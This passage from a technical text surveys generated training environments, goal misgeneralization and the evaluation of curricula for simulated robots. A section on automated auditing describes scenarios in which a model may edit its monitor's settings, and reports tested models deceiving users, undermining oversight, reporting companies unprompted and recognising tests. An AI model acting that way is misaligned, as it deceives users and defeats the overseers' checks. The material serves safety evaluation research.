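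Huang and colleagues' results support using real tasks first. Training on 300 original software tasks raised the student's score from 47.7% to 52.1%, a larger gain than from 300 generated tasks. If progress then stops, the designer can adapt the tasks the student always or never solves while keeping the existing checker. Writing entire environments becomes worthwhile when the recorded tasks omit important situations, or when the agent will have to use tools and services for which there are no records.

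## Whether the agent learns the intended goal

Even when every generated environment works and every checker is right, a student can earn the full reward in training while pursuing a goal nobody intended. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" then produce the same behaviour in nearly every training maze. If the mouse has learned to go to the corner, it will still run there skilfully when the cheese is somewhere else.

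In goal misgeneralization, a trained agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it in use. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 in the platform game CoinRun. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts that the agents were trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was elsewhere, they still avoided the obstacles but ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin.

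A competent agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than one that fails, like the student that never learned to walk around walls, because it applies its skill to that goal. Training that improves skill without correcting the goal could therefore increase the harm, and most of the evidence for generated levels so far is about skill.

### Levels that tell two goals apart

The mouse's reward function is correct, since it gives reward only for reaching the cheese. The problem is the training levels, where the cheese is almost always in the corner. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalize this problem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call the unintended goal a proxy goal and classify levels by comparing it with the intended goal.

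- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. Mazes with the cheese in the corner are like this. So are mazes where walls seal off the cheese, because every policy earns zero there.
- A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return for the intended goal. Most mazes with the cheese away from the corner are like this.

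The constant C sets how severe the mistake has to be. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that earlier work by Langosco and colleagues required a misgeneralizing policy to earn a low reward but did not formally define "low".

The risk arises because a larger share of levels is distinguishing in use (β) than in training (α). The worst case is α close to zero and β close to one. Suppose a warehouse robot is rewarded for putting fragile goods in a padded tray, and nearly all the fragile goods in its training levels come in small boxes. The robot may learn to put small boxes in the tray. It would then earn high returns in training but could fail to put a large vase in the tray when a customer orders one.

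### What the two theorems prove

Training rarely finds the best possible policy, so both theorems allow an error of ε. Theorem 1 deals with training for the highest average return, where returns lie between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy with all of these properties:

- its average return in training is within ε of the best;
- in use, it pursues the proxy goal as well as any policy can;
- in use, its average return for the intended goal is more than β × C below the best.

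The proof constructs such a policy, which pursues the proxy goal on non-distinguishing levels and loses nothing there. It can lose at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α.

If one training level in 10,000 distinguishes the goals, always going to the corner lowers the average return by at most 0.0001. Nobody will notice that loss when the measured return fluctuates by 0.01 between evaluations. But if 95% of the levels in use distinguish the goals and C is 0.8, the same policy's average return is more than 0.76 below the best average.

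Theorem 2 concerns minimax regret, which means making a policy's largest regret over all levels as small as possible. If the student can see the whole level, one policy can in principle be optimal on every level, so this minimum is zero. A policy within ε of the minimum then has regret of at most ε on each level. Its average return in deployment is therefore within ε of the best possible for any mix of levels from the level space.

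In the example, suppose going to the corner has a regret of 0.9 on the one level in 10,000. When levels are drawn at random, that level adds 0.00009 to the average regret. A regret-maximising generator would supply only that level, which raises the average regret to 0.9 and gives the student a strong incentive to change. The generator can do this without any information about the mouse's preference for corners or whether corners matter, as long as it can detect that the mouse could have earned much more.

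The comparison favours minimax regret somewhat less than the theorems suggest, because the same ε is a much stricter requirement under that rule. A policy within 0.001 of the best average can fail completely on one level in a thousand, but one within 0.001 of minimax regret has to be nearly perfect on every level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse of Theorem 2, that any policy within ε of the best on every possible mix of levels must be within ε of minimax regret. So Theorem 2 identifies the right target but doesn't show that training can reach it.

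Theorem 1 is also limited because it shows only that a student can learn the wrong goal. Which goal it learns also depends on what its network learns most easily. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied this in a maze with a dish that usually held the cheese. The student's input is a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of object. When one grid marked the dish and one marked the cheese, every training method was fairly robust, even with few distinguishing levels. When several identical grids marked the dish, students trained by domain randomisation became much more likely to seek the dish, while the results of regret-based training changed little.

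### Three grid worlds

The main experiments used the following environments, each a 13-by-13 grid with random walls that the student sees in full.

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | reach the top-left corner | cheese in the corner | cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | cheese on the dish | cheese and dish placed separately |
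| Keys and chests | open chests, which uses up keys | collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained students by domain randomisation, robust PLR and ACCEL. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in the random source from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as baselines, and tested the students on 256 levels from the distinguishing source. ACCEL's edits could move walls or the mouse but couldn't turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

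The two regret-based methods estimated regret in one of two ways. The practical estimate subtracts the student's current average return from the highest return it has achieved on the level, much as MaxMC does. The other replaces that highest return with the true maximum, which a separate program calculates by solving the level. Few designers could calculate this maximum for a real task, so the results that use it show what better estimates might achieve.

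In the corner and key environments, domain randomisation produced students with the wrong goal until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the dish environment, the threshold was about 1%. These students had learned the proxy goal rather than failed to learn the task. They still did well on non-distinguishing levels, but on distinguishing ones they reached the corner or the dish, or hoarded keys.

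Domain randomisation failed even though the student saw some counterexamples. A run in the corner environment used 200 million steps, in rounds of 128 steps on 256 parallel copies of the game. If each copy got a new level every round, the student trained on about 1.6 million mazes. At a share of 1%, roughly 16,000 of them came from the source that puts the cheese anywhere, and the student still learned to go to the corner.

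At that share, the agent learned the intended goal under every regret-based method, and under some it did so at lower shares too. ACCEL with the true maximum was robust in all three environments at every share above zero. At a share of 0.001%, its random source would have supplied only about 16 distinguishing levels in a whole run of the corner environment. ACCEL could make slightly changed copies of the useful ones until the copies filled much of the buffer, whereas PLR could only replay them.

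Regret-based runs took about twice as long as domain randomisation, but the extra time doesn't explain the difference in results. In the dish environment, the researchers ran domain randomisation for 1.5 billion steps, more than seven times the usual length. The agent eventually learned the right goal when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing. When the share was lower, domain randomisation still did worse than most regret-based methods did after 200 million steps.

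A generator that minimises the student's return does not work as a substitute. In the corner environment, about 80% of the levels in the generator's buffer were unsolvable for most training mixes, compared with 18% of random non-distinguishing levels. The resulting students performed poorly even on ordinary mazes.

### Where regret-based training still failed

With the practical estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in the key environment. If the mouse always collects all ten keys before it opens the three chests, its best return so far is about the same as its usual return, so the estimated regret is close to zero even though a more direct route would earn more. With so few chests, the mouse is unlikely to find the better route by accident. In the corner environment, one lucky visit to the cheese is enough to make the estimated regret high. If the mouse once reached the cheese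 by chance at step 21 but now earns nothing, its best return is 0.999^20, or 0.98, and its estimated regret is also 0.98.

ACCEL's ability to copy levels made this failure worse. Its edits multiplied the levels with high estimated regret, which in the key environment were not the distinguishing ones. Rutherford and colleagues found a similar weakness in regret estimates when they looked at PLR's buffers, but in their case the weakness wasted training, while here it also leaves the student with the wrong goal.

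Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one maze from the corner environment and tested students with the cheese in each of 122 positions. Students trained with the better methods succeeded with more positions, but some that did well on average still ignored the cheese in particular places. An average over random test levels would hide these failures, so a designer should also vary one feature at a time and look at each result separately.

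### What happens when an assumption fails

Theorem 2 applies only if the level space includes the distinguishing levels. If the designer fixes the cheese in the corner, no choice of walls will separate the two goals. When the random source contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL taught the intended goal only when its edits could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests. The designer had to let those features vary, but didn't have to guess which proxy goal the student would learn. A practical approach is to list everything that always accompanies success in the training levels, such as a place, a colour or a box size, and let each item vary independently. This conflicts with the advice to preserve real regularities, like moss near the goal. A compromise is to break each regularity in a small share of levels and let the generator select more of those levels if the student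 fails on them.

If the designer can't produce distinguishing levels, the agent can ask for help in unfamiliar situations. CHAI's *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), which summarises work by Trinh, Plaut and colleagues, reports that this mostly reduces the problem but that current methods have substantial weaknesses. Another approach is to predict the learned goal from how the agent was trained. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments. With such predictions, a designer would know where to look for problems, but would still need suitable training to correct the goal.

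The reward must also be right on the distinguishing levels. Suppose the maze reward mistakenly checks whether the mouse has reached the corner rather than the cheese, and the programmer missed the bug by testing only levels with the cheese in the corner. A mouse that goes to the corner has zero regret everywhere. One that goes for the cheese has high regret on exactly the levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the generator supplies more of them and the mouse learns not to pursue the intended goal. Under domain randomisation the same bug would have less effect, because those levels are rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may well be wrong in such unusual cases. The designer should therefore inspect the levels that the generator selects most often and work out by hand what the reward should be, which is much less work than checking rewards over the whole level space.

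The generator also has to find the distinguishing levels, though in theory it can be somewhat imperfect. If the regret on its levels is always within η of the largest possible, the shortfall in use grows from ε to at most ε + η. In the key environment, the regret estimate used in practice was evidently too inaccurate for this guarantee to help.

Finally, Theorem 2 assumes that the student sees the whole level, whereas the student in Dennis and colleagues' mazes sees only a 5-by-5 area. When part of the level is hidden, the shortfall that the theorem allows grows by the difference between the lowest worst-case regret achievable over the whole level space and the lowest average regret achievable in use. In the example with the T-shaped mazes, the student can only guess, so the lowest worst-case regret is 1. If only ordinary mazes occur in use, the lowest average regret is 0. The allowed shortfall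 is then at least 1, which is more than the reward in any ordinary maze, so the theorem guarantees nothing. To deal with this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement like that of Beukman and colleagues.

### Generated scenarios for language models

Dennis and colleagues hoped in 2020 that generated environments would expose problem cases before deployment. The grid-world results support this on a small scale, because the generator found rare levels where the student pursued the wrong goal. For language models, the closest counterpart is automated testing, where a program generates situations to find bad behaviour, but the model isn't trained on them.

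Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool of this kind. A test goes as follows.

1. A researcher writes a short "seed instruction". In one example, a clinical assistant reads a memo saying that administrators will shut down systems that favour expensive treatments. The assistant can also edit the settings of the program that monitors it.
2. A language model called the auditor plays the user and simulates the tools and files.
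3. The auditor adapts to what the tested model does. If an approach gets nowhere, it can roll the conversation back and try another.
4. A judge, also a language model, scores the conversation on 36 dimensions, such as deception of the user. Researchers then read the conversations with the most worrying scores.

Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 seeds and found deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and cooperation with harmful requests. The researchers also wrote scenarios in which a company had done nothing wrong, to test whether models report wrongdoing partly because reporting seems to fit the story. Models with powerful tools and instructions to act on their own still sometimes tried to report the company, though less often, even for something as plainly harmless as putting sugar in candy. This suggests that they were partly responding to the story's resemblance to a scandal. In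 most stories, "report what looks like a scandal" leads to the same action as "report serious harm", so a harmless scandal works as a distinguishing level.

Searching for such cases can find rare misbehaviour that sampling ordinary use would probably miss. If a model misbehaves in one ordinary conversation in 10,000, a random sample of 362 conversations has less than a 4% chance of including an example. An auditor can steer towards the situations where misbehaviour is likely. But its results can't be used to estimate how often the behaviour will occur in use, and Anthropic advises using the scores mainly to compare models.

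Petri has limits much like those of a regret-based generator. People have to supply the seeds, because Anthropic found that models were good at producing variations but poor at inventing realistic scenarios from nothing. A kind of problem nobody has thought of may therefore go untested. The judge can also be wrong. Scores from two runs of the same judge on the same conversations typically had a correlation of only 0.75 to 0.85, and GPT-5 appeared to judge some OpenAI models more leniently than other judges did. There is no true maximum to check these scores against, as there is in the mazes, so people have to read a sample of the conversations, including some that scored well.

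### When the model recognises the test

More seriously, many capable models can tell when they are being tested and may behave better then. A model that follows the rule "behave well" acts the same in every recognisable test as one that follows "behave well when this looks like a test". In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' terms, all such tests are non-distinguishing, so adding more of them would not reveal which rule the model follows.

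Generated scenarios contain many clues that they are artificial. In one Petri scenario, the messages were dated before the tested model's training data ended. The auditor's simulated users also used the word "curious" 233 times as often as in a large collection of human chats, and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports two ways to make models less likely to recognise that they are being tested. A classifier checks each of the auditor's actions and triggers a rewrite if the action looks implausible. People also edited the seeds to add detail and make the planted opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious. Together, these changes reduced the rate at which Claude models recognised the test by a median of 47.3%. With that reduction, a model that had mentioned a test in 20% of conversations would do so in about 10.5%.

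That measure counts only cases where the model states its suspicion, and Anthropic had no concrete evidence of how the changes affected unstated suspicions. Rates of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar for most models, perhaps because recognising the test had not affected their behaviour much, or perhaps because they still recognised it without mentioning it. The results can't separate these explanations. The changes also led some models to miss the subtler opportunities to misbehave, so those cases don't show whether the models would have resisted had they noticed.

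Giving a model unusual authority and access to secrets may signal a test, however natural the messages are, but removing the authority would remove what the researcher wants to examine. Clues that come from the software are easier to remove. For Petri's third version, Anthropic describes an add-on, Dish, that can run tests with the model's real system prompt (its standing instructions) and the software that surrounds it in actual use. The same version connects Petri to Bloom, a tool that examines one chosen behaviour in more depth, which helps once a broad search has found something suspicious.

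If a developer trains away bad behaviour using the same scenarios that revealed it, the model could learn to behave well only in scenarios of that style. The developer should therefore keep some scenarios back for testing, preferably from a different generator. Anthropic followed this principle when it had Claude search for ways to correct ten known alignment failures in other models. The best methods also worked on benchmarks that Claude had not seen during its search, and on Petri. This is encouraging evidence that such corrections can carry over to new scenarios, but a model might still recognise those scenarios as tests.

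## Checking whether generated environments helped

A designer generates training levels because nobody can describe the test environment, and evaluation is limited for the same reason. Somebody had to think of every test level, even those kept out of training. If nobody at the warehouse has imagined a leaking container, it will be missing from the level space and probably from the tests, so even a perfect test score is no evidence that the robot can handle one.

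Held-out tests can still expose failures, and they can show that one way of choosing levels works better than another on known kinds of difficulty. They are more informative when written by someone who didn't design the level space, because two people are less likely to overlook the same thing. Recorded real cases are better still, because they can include difficulties that nobody thought of.

Recordings can also be used to estimate roughly how often the robot will meet kinds of situation that they don't contain. Suppose the staff sort 200 recorded picks into kinds of situation, and 12 of the picks are the only example of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate is then that about 12/200, or 6%, of future picks will be of new kinds. This figure depends on how finely the staff divide the kinds, and it assumes that the warehouse stays the same. But a designer who gets 6% should plan for situations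 that no test has covered, for instance by letting the robot stop and call a person.

### Setting up a fair comparison

The designer has to train some students with the generator and others without it, then compare their scores. A high score alone doesn't show that the generator helped, because a student trained without it might have scored just as well.

1. Train students with the generator and with simpler methods: uniform random levels, random levels that are mostly easy, and a hand-made sequence. Keep the network, the learning algorithm and the reward the same.
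2. Give every method the same number of environment steps.
3. Choose the settings of each method on validation levels, and use the test levels only once, at the end.
4. Test on new random levels and on structured levels that no method trained on.
5. Report the average success rate and the average over the worst quarter of levels.
6. Repeat the training with at least five random seeds.
7. Check that the students can still do the easiest version of the task.

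The step count should include steps used only to score levels. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared fourteen ways of choosing terrain for simulated four-legged robots. The methods that replay levels from a buffer used a fifth to a quarter of their steps for scoring. On one robot, ACCEL's student learned from only 786 million of its billion steps. The comparison did not count the steps taken by PAIRED's second agent, so PAIRED simulated twice as many steps as the others and took 1.8 to 1.9 times as long. If PAIRED had performed best, the extra simulation could have been the reason.

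Where simulation takes very little computation, it may be fairer to compare methods at equal computing time than at equal numbers of steps. Rutherford and colleagues gave SFL fewer training updates in two of their simulators so that it used no more time than the other methods. The designer should give each method the same amount of whichever resource is scarce and also report how much of the other each one used.

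Several seeds are necessary because two runs of the same method can produce very different students. If each method has five runs whose scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the averages of two methods must differ by about 7 points to be significant at the 5% level in a standard test. If the standard deviation is 1 point, a difference of 1.5 points is enough.

The check on easy skills tests whether students that practise hard cases have lost the basics. Gilewicz and colleagues tested every robot on flat ground. Unitree's four-legged Go1 succeeded there in 38.7% of attempts after training with one version of PAIRED, compared with 65.7% after training on uniform random terrain. Even a Go1 that followed its commands perfectly would succeed only about 70% of the time, because it had to end at least a certain distance from its starting point and the commands sometimes made it turn. The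 PAIRED result is still a serious failure, since training on random terrain brought the robot close to that maximum.

Two methods with the same average success rate may also succeed on different levels. One robot may manage the stairs and fall on the slopes while another does the opposite, and both will score 50%. Comparing success rates on each level reveals this, but chance also produces differences. If two identical policies each make 40 attempts on every level and succeed half the time, their success rates on a level will differ by about 9 points on average. Only larger differences suggest that the methods have different strengths.

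### Why the worst levels need fresh episodes

A student's average success rate on its worst levels is the most direct test of whether it is robust, but this average is easy to underestimate. Running a few episodes on each level, sorting the levels by success rate and averaging the bottom quarter makes every student look worse than it is, because the bottom quarter includes levels where the student was merely unlucky.

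Suppose all levels are equally hard, with a true success rate of 0.5, and the student makes four attempts on each. It will fail every attempt on one level in 16 and succeed exactly once on a quarter of the levels. The quarter of levels that appears hardest consists of those with no successes and most of those with one. Its average measured success rate is 0.19, although its true rate is 0.5. With ten attempts per level, the measured rate rises only to 0.30.

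The remedy is to rank the levels on one set of episodes and measure success on another. Gilewicz and colleagues run every level twice, rank on the first pass and score on the second, then swap the passes and average the two results. In a simulation of the example with 2,000 levels, this gave 0.49. Rutherford and colleagues similarly made ten attempts on each of their 10,000 random levels to find the worst ones, then ran new episodes on those.

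Scoring levels on fresh episodes removes the bias from luck, but it doesn't make the ranking accurate. Suppose the true success rate is 0.2 on a quarter of the levels and 0.6 on the rest. With four attempts per level, about a third of the levels ranked in the bottom quarter actually belong to the easier group. The estimated success rate for the bottom quarter is 0.13 when the same episodes are used for ranking and scoring, and 0.34 when fresh episodes are used for scoring, while the true rate on the hardest quarter is 0.2. With 20 attempts per level, the two estimates are 0.20 and 0.22. A designer who cares about the worst levels should use fresh episodes and make enough attempts to identify those levels reliably.

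The quadruped results may contain an example of this. On one robot, uniform random training scored 84.5% over all the milder random terrains and 84.6% over the quarter of them ranked worst. Either the terrains hardly differed in difficulty for that robot, or four attempts were too few to rank them.

### The maze results of 2020

Dennis and colleagues tested whether training on generated levels prepares students for unfamiliar mazes. They trained five students per method, each from a different random seed, and gave every student ten attempts at each test maze. The table shows the share of successful attempts in the two hardest mazes, both designed by a person.

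| Training method | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Worst-case generator | 10% | 0% |
| Uniform random levels | 0% | 0% |

The comparison was careful in giving every method an equal search for good settings and in choosing the settings for this test on separate validation mazes. Structured mazes are needed because every method did well on the easier tests, where the mazes differed from the training mazes only in their number of walls. The one exception was worst-case training, which did significantly worse with 50 walls.

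But 50 attempts by five students are much less informative than 50 independent attempts. A score of 40% could mean that every student succeeds four times in ten, or that two students always succeed and the other three never do. The scores of zero are also uncertain. If the attempts were independent, we could be 95% confident after 50 failures that the true success rate was below about 6%. But if some training runs produce a capable student and others don't, five failed runs would only let us conclude, with the same confidence, that fewer than about 45% of runs succeed.

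Rutherford and colleagues also object to hand-designed test levels in general, arguing that the choice of a few mazes is arbitrary and doesn't test the claim that a student copes with its worst solvable levels. Their own random test levels avoid both problems, but they all come from the level space, so they can't reveal what the level space lacks. A designer who doesn't know the test environment needs both hand-designed and random test levels. The PAIRED results show that students can learn skills from generated levels that they don't learn from random ones, but those results come from one simulated task and two mazes.

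### Fourteen curricula on five simulated robots

Gilewicz and colleagues published a much broader comparison as a preprint in October 2026. It covers five four-legged robots: Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour, Boston Dynamics' Spot, and W01-TEK, built by Wrocław University of Science and Technology. They trained each robot on fourteen curricula with five seeds per curriculum, for a total of 350 runs. Runs lasted 300 million steps for W01-TEK and a billion for the other robots.

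The robot has to walk in a commanded direction at a commanded speed, and its policy can't see the ground. An attempt succeeds if the robot never falls and ends far enough from where it started. Eight parameters define the terrain, with lengths scaled to the size of each robot.

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Height of random bumps | 0 to 10 cm |
| Spacing of the bumps | 20 cm to 1 m |
| Slope | 20° downhill to 18° uphill |
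| Height of steps | 8 cm down to 5 cm up |
| Width of steps | 15 to 60 cm |
| Width of trenches | 0 to 6 cm |
| Height of blocks | 0 to 6 cm |
| Size of blocks | 15 to 60 cm |

A difficulty setting d between 0 and 1 shrinks any terrain θ towards flat ground:

θ_d = θ_flat + d × (θ − θ_flat)

At d = 0.25, for example, a terrain with a 16° slope and 4 cm steps becomes one with a 4° slope and 1 cm steps.

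Each robot was tested on four sets of terrain. Three contained random terrain, at d = 0.25, d = 0.5 and full difficulty. The fourth contained seven families of structured terrain that no method trained on: stairs up, stairs down, slopes up, slopes down, trenches, waves and random blocks. For each of the 20 combinations of robot and test set, the "top group" is the method with the highest average and every method that was not significantly worse.

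| Curriculum | How it chooses training terrain | Top groups (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain ladder | Starts with milder versions of random terrains and makes each one harder or easier according to the robot's success | 13 |
| ACCEL | Edits easy terrains that score well on positive value loss | 11 |
| Mixed random | Random terrain at a random difficulty | 7 |
| ACCEL with learning progress | As ACCEL, but scores a terrain by how much the return has improved since the last visit | 7 |
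| PAIRED with mutual imitation | A learned generator; the student and the second agent imitate each other | 7 |
| SFL-style replay | Replays uniform random terrains with high learnability | 5 |
| ACCEL with growth | As ACCEL, but edits also enlarge the features | 5 |
| PAIRED with edits | ACCEL's edits, scored by the gap between the two agents | 5 |
| Easy random | Random terrain at d = 0.1 throughout | 4 |
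| ACCEL with growth and learnability | As ACCEL with growth, but scored by learnability | 4 |
| PAIRED | A learned generator | 1 |
| Uniform random | Random terrain at full difficulty | 0 |
| Robust PLR | Replays uniform random terrains with high positive value loss | 0 |
| PAIRED with one-way imitation | A learned generator; the student imitates the second agent | 0 |

No method was in the top group everywhere. The most successful, the terrain ladder, is a modified version of the curriculum that developers of walking robots normally use. Each random terrain starts at a difficulty between 0 and 0.5. Its difficulty rises by 0.1 when at least half of the attempts succeed, and falls when the robot covers less than half the distance it should have. The rule is hand-written, but it adjusts difficulty to the student's performance, so the ladder's success supports a simple form of adaptation rather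 than a fixed course. The ladder needs no score or buffer, but the designer must know which direction is easier. For terrain, that is towards flat ground, and for a warehouse bin it might be fewer objects with more space between them.

A method can be in the top group without being good. On W01-TEK's mildest random terrain, PAIRED with mutual imitation was in the top group with an average of 70.3% and a standard deviation of 26.4 points, because its results varied too much for the statistical test to rule it out. Training on easy random terrain averaged 90.2% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points but was not in the group. PAIRED with mutual imitation led every test on Spot, with 23.2% on the structured terrain against 9.9% for uniform random training, but it almost never succeeded on the Go2.

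### Adaptive selection or an easy start

Unlike uniform random training, ACCEL starts with easy terrain and then selects and edits what the student trains on. If ACCEL does better, either difference could be the cause. Gilewicz and colleagues therefore included easy random and mixed random terrain, which change the difficulty without selecting anything. The table gives success rates in percent, first on random terrain at d = 0.25 and then on the structured terrain.

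| Curriculum | W01-TEK | Go1 | Go2 | Barkour | Spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 84.5 / 52.5 | 34.9 / 30.2 | 20.0 / 20.4 | 20.9 / 22.3 | 14.9 / 9.9 |
| Easy random | 90.2 / 55.4 | 61.6 / 38.6 | 33.2 / 23.8 | 59.5 / 28.3 | 14.1 / 8.0 |
| Mixed random | 89.9 / 58.5 | 61.2 / 42.5 | 25.9 / 27.4 | 36.4 / 34.2 | 16.2 / 11.8 |
| Robust PLR | 86.9 / 55.1 | 45.9 / 38.3 | 23.7 / 24.1 | 33.5 / 37.0 | 14.3 / 10.2 |
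| SFL-style replay | 86.3 / 55.9 | 45.1 / 40.5 | 22.0 / 24.8 | 31.1 / 45.2 | 17.0 / 15.4 |
| ACCEL | 90.5 / 57.5 | 53.7 / 45.1 | 27.8 / 33.4 | 54.7 / 38.3 | 17.4 / 17.1 |
| Terrain ladder | 87.7 / 58.9 | 62.3 / 45.8 | 34.1 / 27.7 | 60.1 / 42.8 | 16.5 / 11.9 |

Starting on mild random terrain accounts for most of the improvement. It raised success on the Go1 from 34.9% to 61.6%, while ACCEL reached only 53.7%. On Barkour, the easy start added almost 39 points. A designer who had compared ACCEL only with uniform random levels would have credited the generator with a gain that a one-line change to the random source provides.

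The result also holds at full difficulty, where the test doesn't favour students that trained on mild terrain. On the Go1, students given uniform random training solved 3.9% of full-difficulty terrains, the kind they had trained on. Those given easy random training solved 13.2% without having trained on any, and those trained with the ladder solved 19.1%. A robot that can't yet walk probably falls so quickly on rough ground that it learns little there.

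Selection has an effect even without an easy start. Robust PLR and uniform random training draw from the same full-difficulty terrains, so neither starts on easy ones. Compared with uniform random training, Robust PLR improved success on mild random terrain by 11 points on the Go1 and 13 on Barkour, but made no significant difference on the other three robots.

On the structured terrain, ACCEL beat easy random training on all five robots, by 2 to 10 points. That lead could come from how ACCEL selects terrain or from harder terrain alone, because easy random training never goes beyond d = 0.1 while ACCEL's edits can make terrain harder. Mixed random terrain is a better control because it covers every difficulty without selection. ACCEL beat it by 6.0 points on the Go2, 5.3 on Spot, 4.1 on Barkour and 2.6 on the Go1, and lost by 1.0 on W01-TEK. The leads on the Go2 and Spot are large compared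 with the variation between seeds, but those on Barkour and the Go1 are less certain. The ladder beat mixed random terrain by 8.6 points on Barkour and 3.3 on the Go1, but by less than half a point on the other robots.

These few points are the best estimate here of what adaptation adds, but they may be too high. Mixed random training spends half its time at difficulties above 0.5, where most of the robots nearly always fail. Random terrain from a better range, such as d between 0 and 0.4, might have closed some of the gap, but Gilewicz and colleagues did not test this.

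The choice of score had a less consistent effect. In ACCEL with growth, replacing positive value loss with learnability improved success on mild random terrain for three robots and reduced it for two. Rutherford and colleagues found a clearer advantage for learnability in their navigation task, where value predictions were poor. In the quadruped benchmark, the value network received a small map of the heights ahead that the policy did not receive. This may have made the value predictions, and the scores based on them, more reliable.

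### Random and held-out terrain

The best method on mild random terrain was not the best on structured terrain for the Go1, the Go2 or Barkour. The largest reversal was on Barkour, where SFL-style replay solved only 31.1% of the mild random terrains, about half as many as the ladder, but led on structured terrain with 45.2%. Methods with similar scores on random terrain can also differ widely on structured terrain. On Barkour's mild random terrain, ACCEL with learning progress scored 59.0% and the ladder scored 60.1%, but on its structured terrain they scored 30.1% and 42.8%.

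Random test terrain at d = 0.25 mixes weak versions of many features, while structured test terrain presents a single feature, often at greater strength. Some structured terrain exceeds the training range. The widest trenches in training were 6 cm, but the test included trenches of 5, 10, 15 and 20 cm. Training on mild mixtures evidently did not prepare the robots equally well for a tall flight of stairs.

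A designer should therefore choose the method by its results on the test that is more like the intended use. If the use is unknown, the structured test is probably the better guide, because it is harder for the student. But its seven families only recombine elements of the training terrain, so it can't show which students would cope with ice, mud or loose gravel.

Testing one feature at a time helps turn such results into limits a designer can use. Gilewicz and colleagues increased one feature, kept everything else flat, and recorded the largest value at which the robot still succeeded half the time. On the Go1, the ladder's students managed upward steps of 4.1 cm, ACCEL's 3.9 cm and SFL-style replay's 3.6 cm. No method got the Go2 or Spot across any trench. For a site with 6 cm steps, these figures are more useful than an average over thousands of random terrains, because they show that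 none of the three methods is good enough.

### How far the quadruped results apply

All 350 runs were in simulation and used one learning algorithm, PPO. Another algorithm might learn more from hard terrain, which would make the easy start less useful. The paper is a preprint, and other groups have had little time to repeat its experiments.

Some of the methods are approximations. The benchmark's version of SFL is PLR with a learnability score and, unlike the original, it never rebuilds its set of levels from scratch, so its five top-group results are weak evidence of how the original would have done. On the Go1 and Barkour, the students were still improving when training ended, so the ranking might change in longer runs.

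The parameter ranges suited W01-TEK much better than the other robots. Gilewicz and colleagues set them so that uniform random terrain would be neither trivial nor mostly impossible for W01-TEK. At full difficulty, the best method solved 43.5% of terrains on that robot but no more than 5.0% on the Go2, Barkour or Spot. Uniform random training might have done better on those three robots if the ranges had been chosen for them.

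The significance tests don't correct for the number of comparisons. There are 13 for each of the 20 top groups, or 260 in all, so a 5% threshold would exclude a dozen or more methods from top groups by chance even if all the methods were equally good. A difference of one or two top groups between methods could therefore be chance, but the difference between 13 and none is too large for that.

The main lesson for a designer is that the comparison is practical to run. Except for the PAIRED family, each run took 0.5 to 0.9 hours on a graphics processor. At that rate, four methods with five seeds each would need 10 to 18 hours, little compared with the work of building a generator. With a simulator a hundred times slower, the same comparison would take 1,000 hours or more, and the designer might have to settle for the ladder and one control.

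### Tests on physical robots

Dennis and colleagues, Rutherford and colleagues, and Gilewicz and colleagues all tested their students only in simulation, so their comparisons can't show whether generated levels improve performance on a physical robot. Rutherford and colleagues argue that students trained in JaxNav should transfer to real robots, because Fan and colleagues moved a multi-robot navigation policy from an equally detailed simulator to the real world. That is a reason to expect JaxNav to be good enough for transfer, but it isn't evidence about which levels to train on.

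To check whether generated levels helped, the designer should compare policies trained with and without them on the same robot. Success with the first policy alone doesn't prove that the levels helped, whether in simulation or on the robot. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 80% to 90% success, the designer needs about 200 attempts with each policy. At a minute per pick, the warehouse robot could finish both sets in about seven hours. The attempts should switch between the policies in random order, so that a fading battery or a change in the light affects both equally. They should also cover several training seeds, for example 40 attempts with each of five students per method, because a difference between just two students could come from their seeds rather than the training methods.

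A robot can make many test runs if the test site is set up for it. *Sim-to-Real Transfer with Incremental Environment Complexity for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a navigation policy trained in a simulated room, where some obstacles stayed put and others moved to random positions each episode. The team then studied the policy's behaviour on the real robot. They instrumented the test area so that the robot could make large numbers of runs without supervision. Their learning program exchanged messages with the simulator in a format that made it easier to switch to the robot.

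Software agents are easier to test in use, because a company can send a random half of its requests to each version. Language-model agents trained on generated environments have made gains on benchmarks, but such gains can't replace a trial like this, because the benchmark tasks also come from somebody's idea of what users want.

### What to change when the results disappoint

The table covers faults that appear when students are compared or tested. Finding the faults in the last two rows requires real cases or a physical trial, because testing in the simulator cannot reveal them.

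| Symptom | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The generator beats uniform random levels but not easy or mixed ones | The gain came from the easy start | Use the simpler method, or test whether the generator helps on structured levels |
| All methods score within a few points of each other | The test is too easy or too hard, or the scores are near the best possible | Work out the maximum score, then test at another difficulty |
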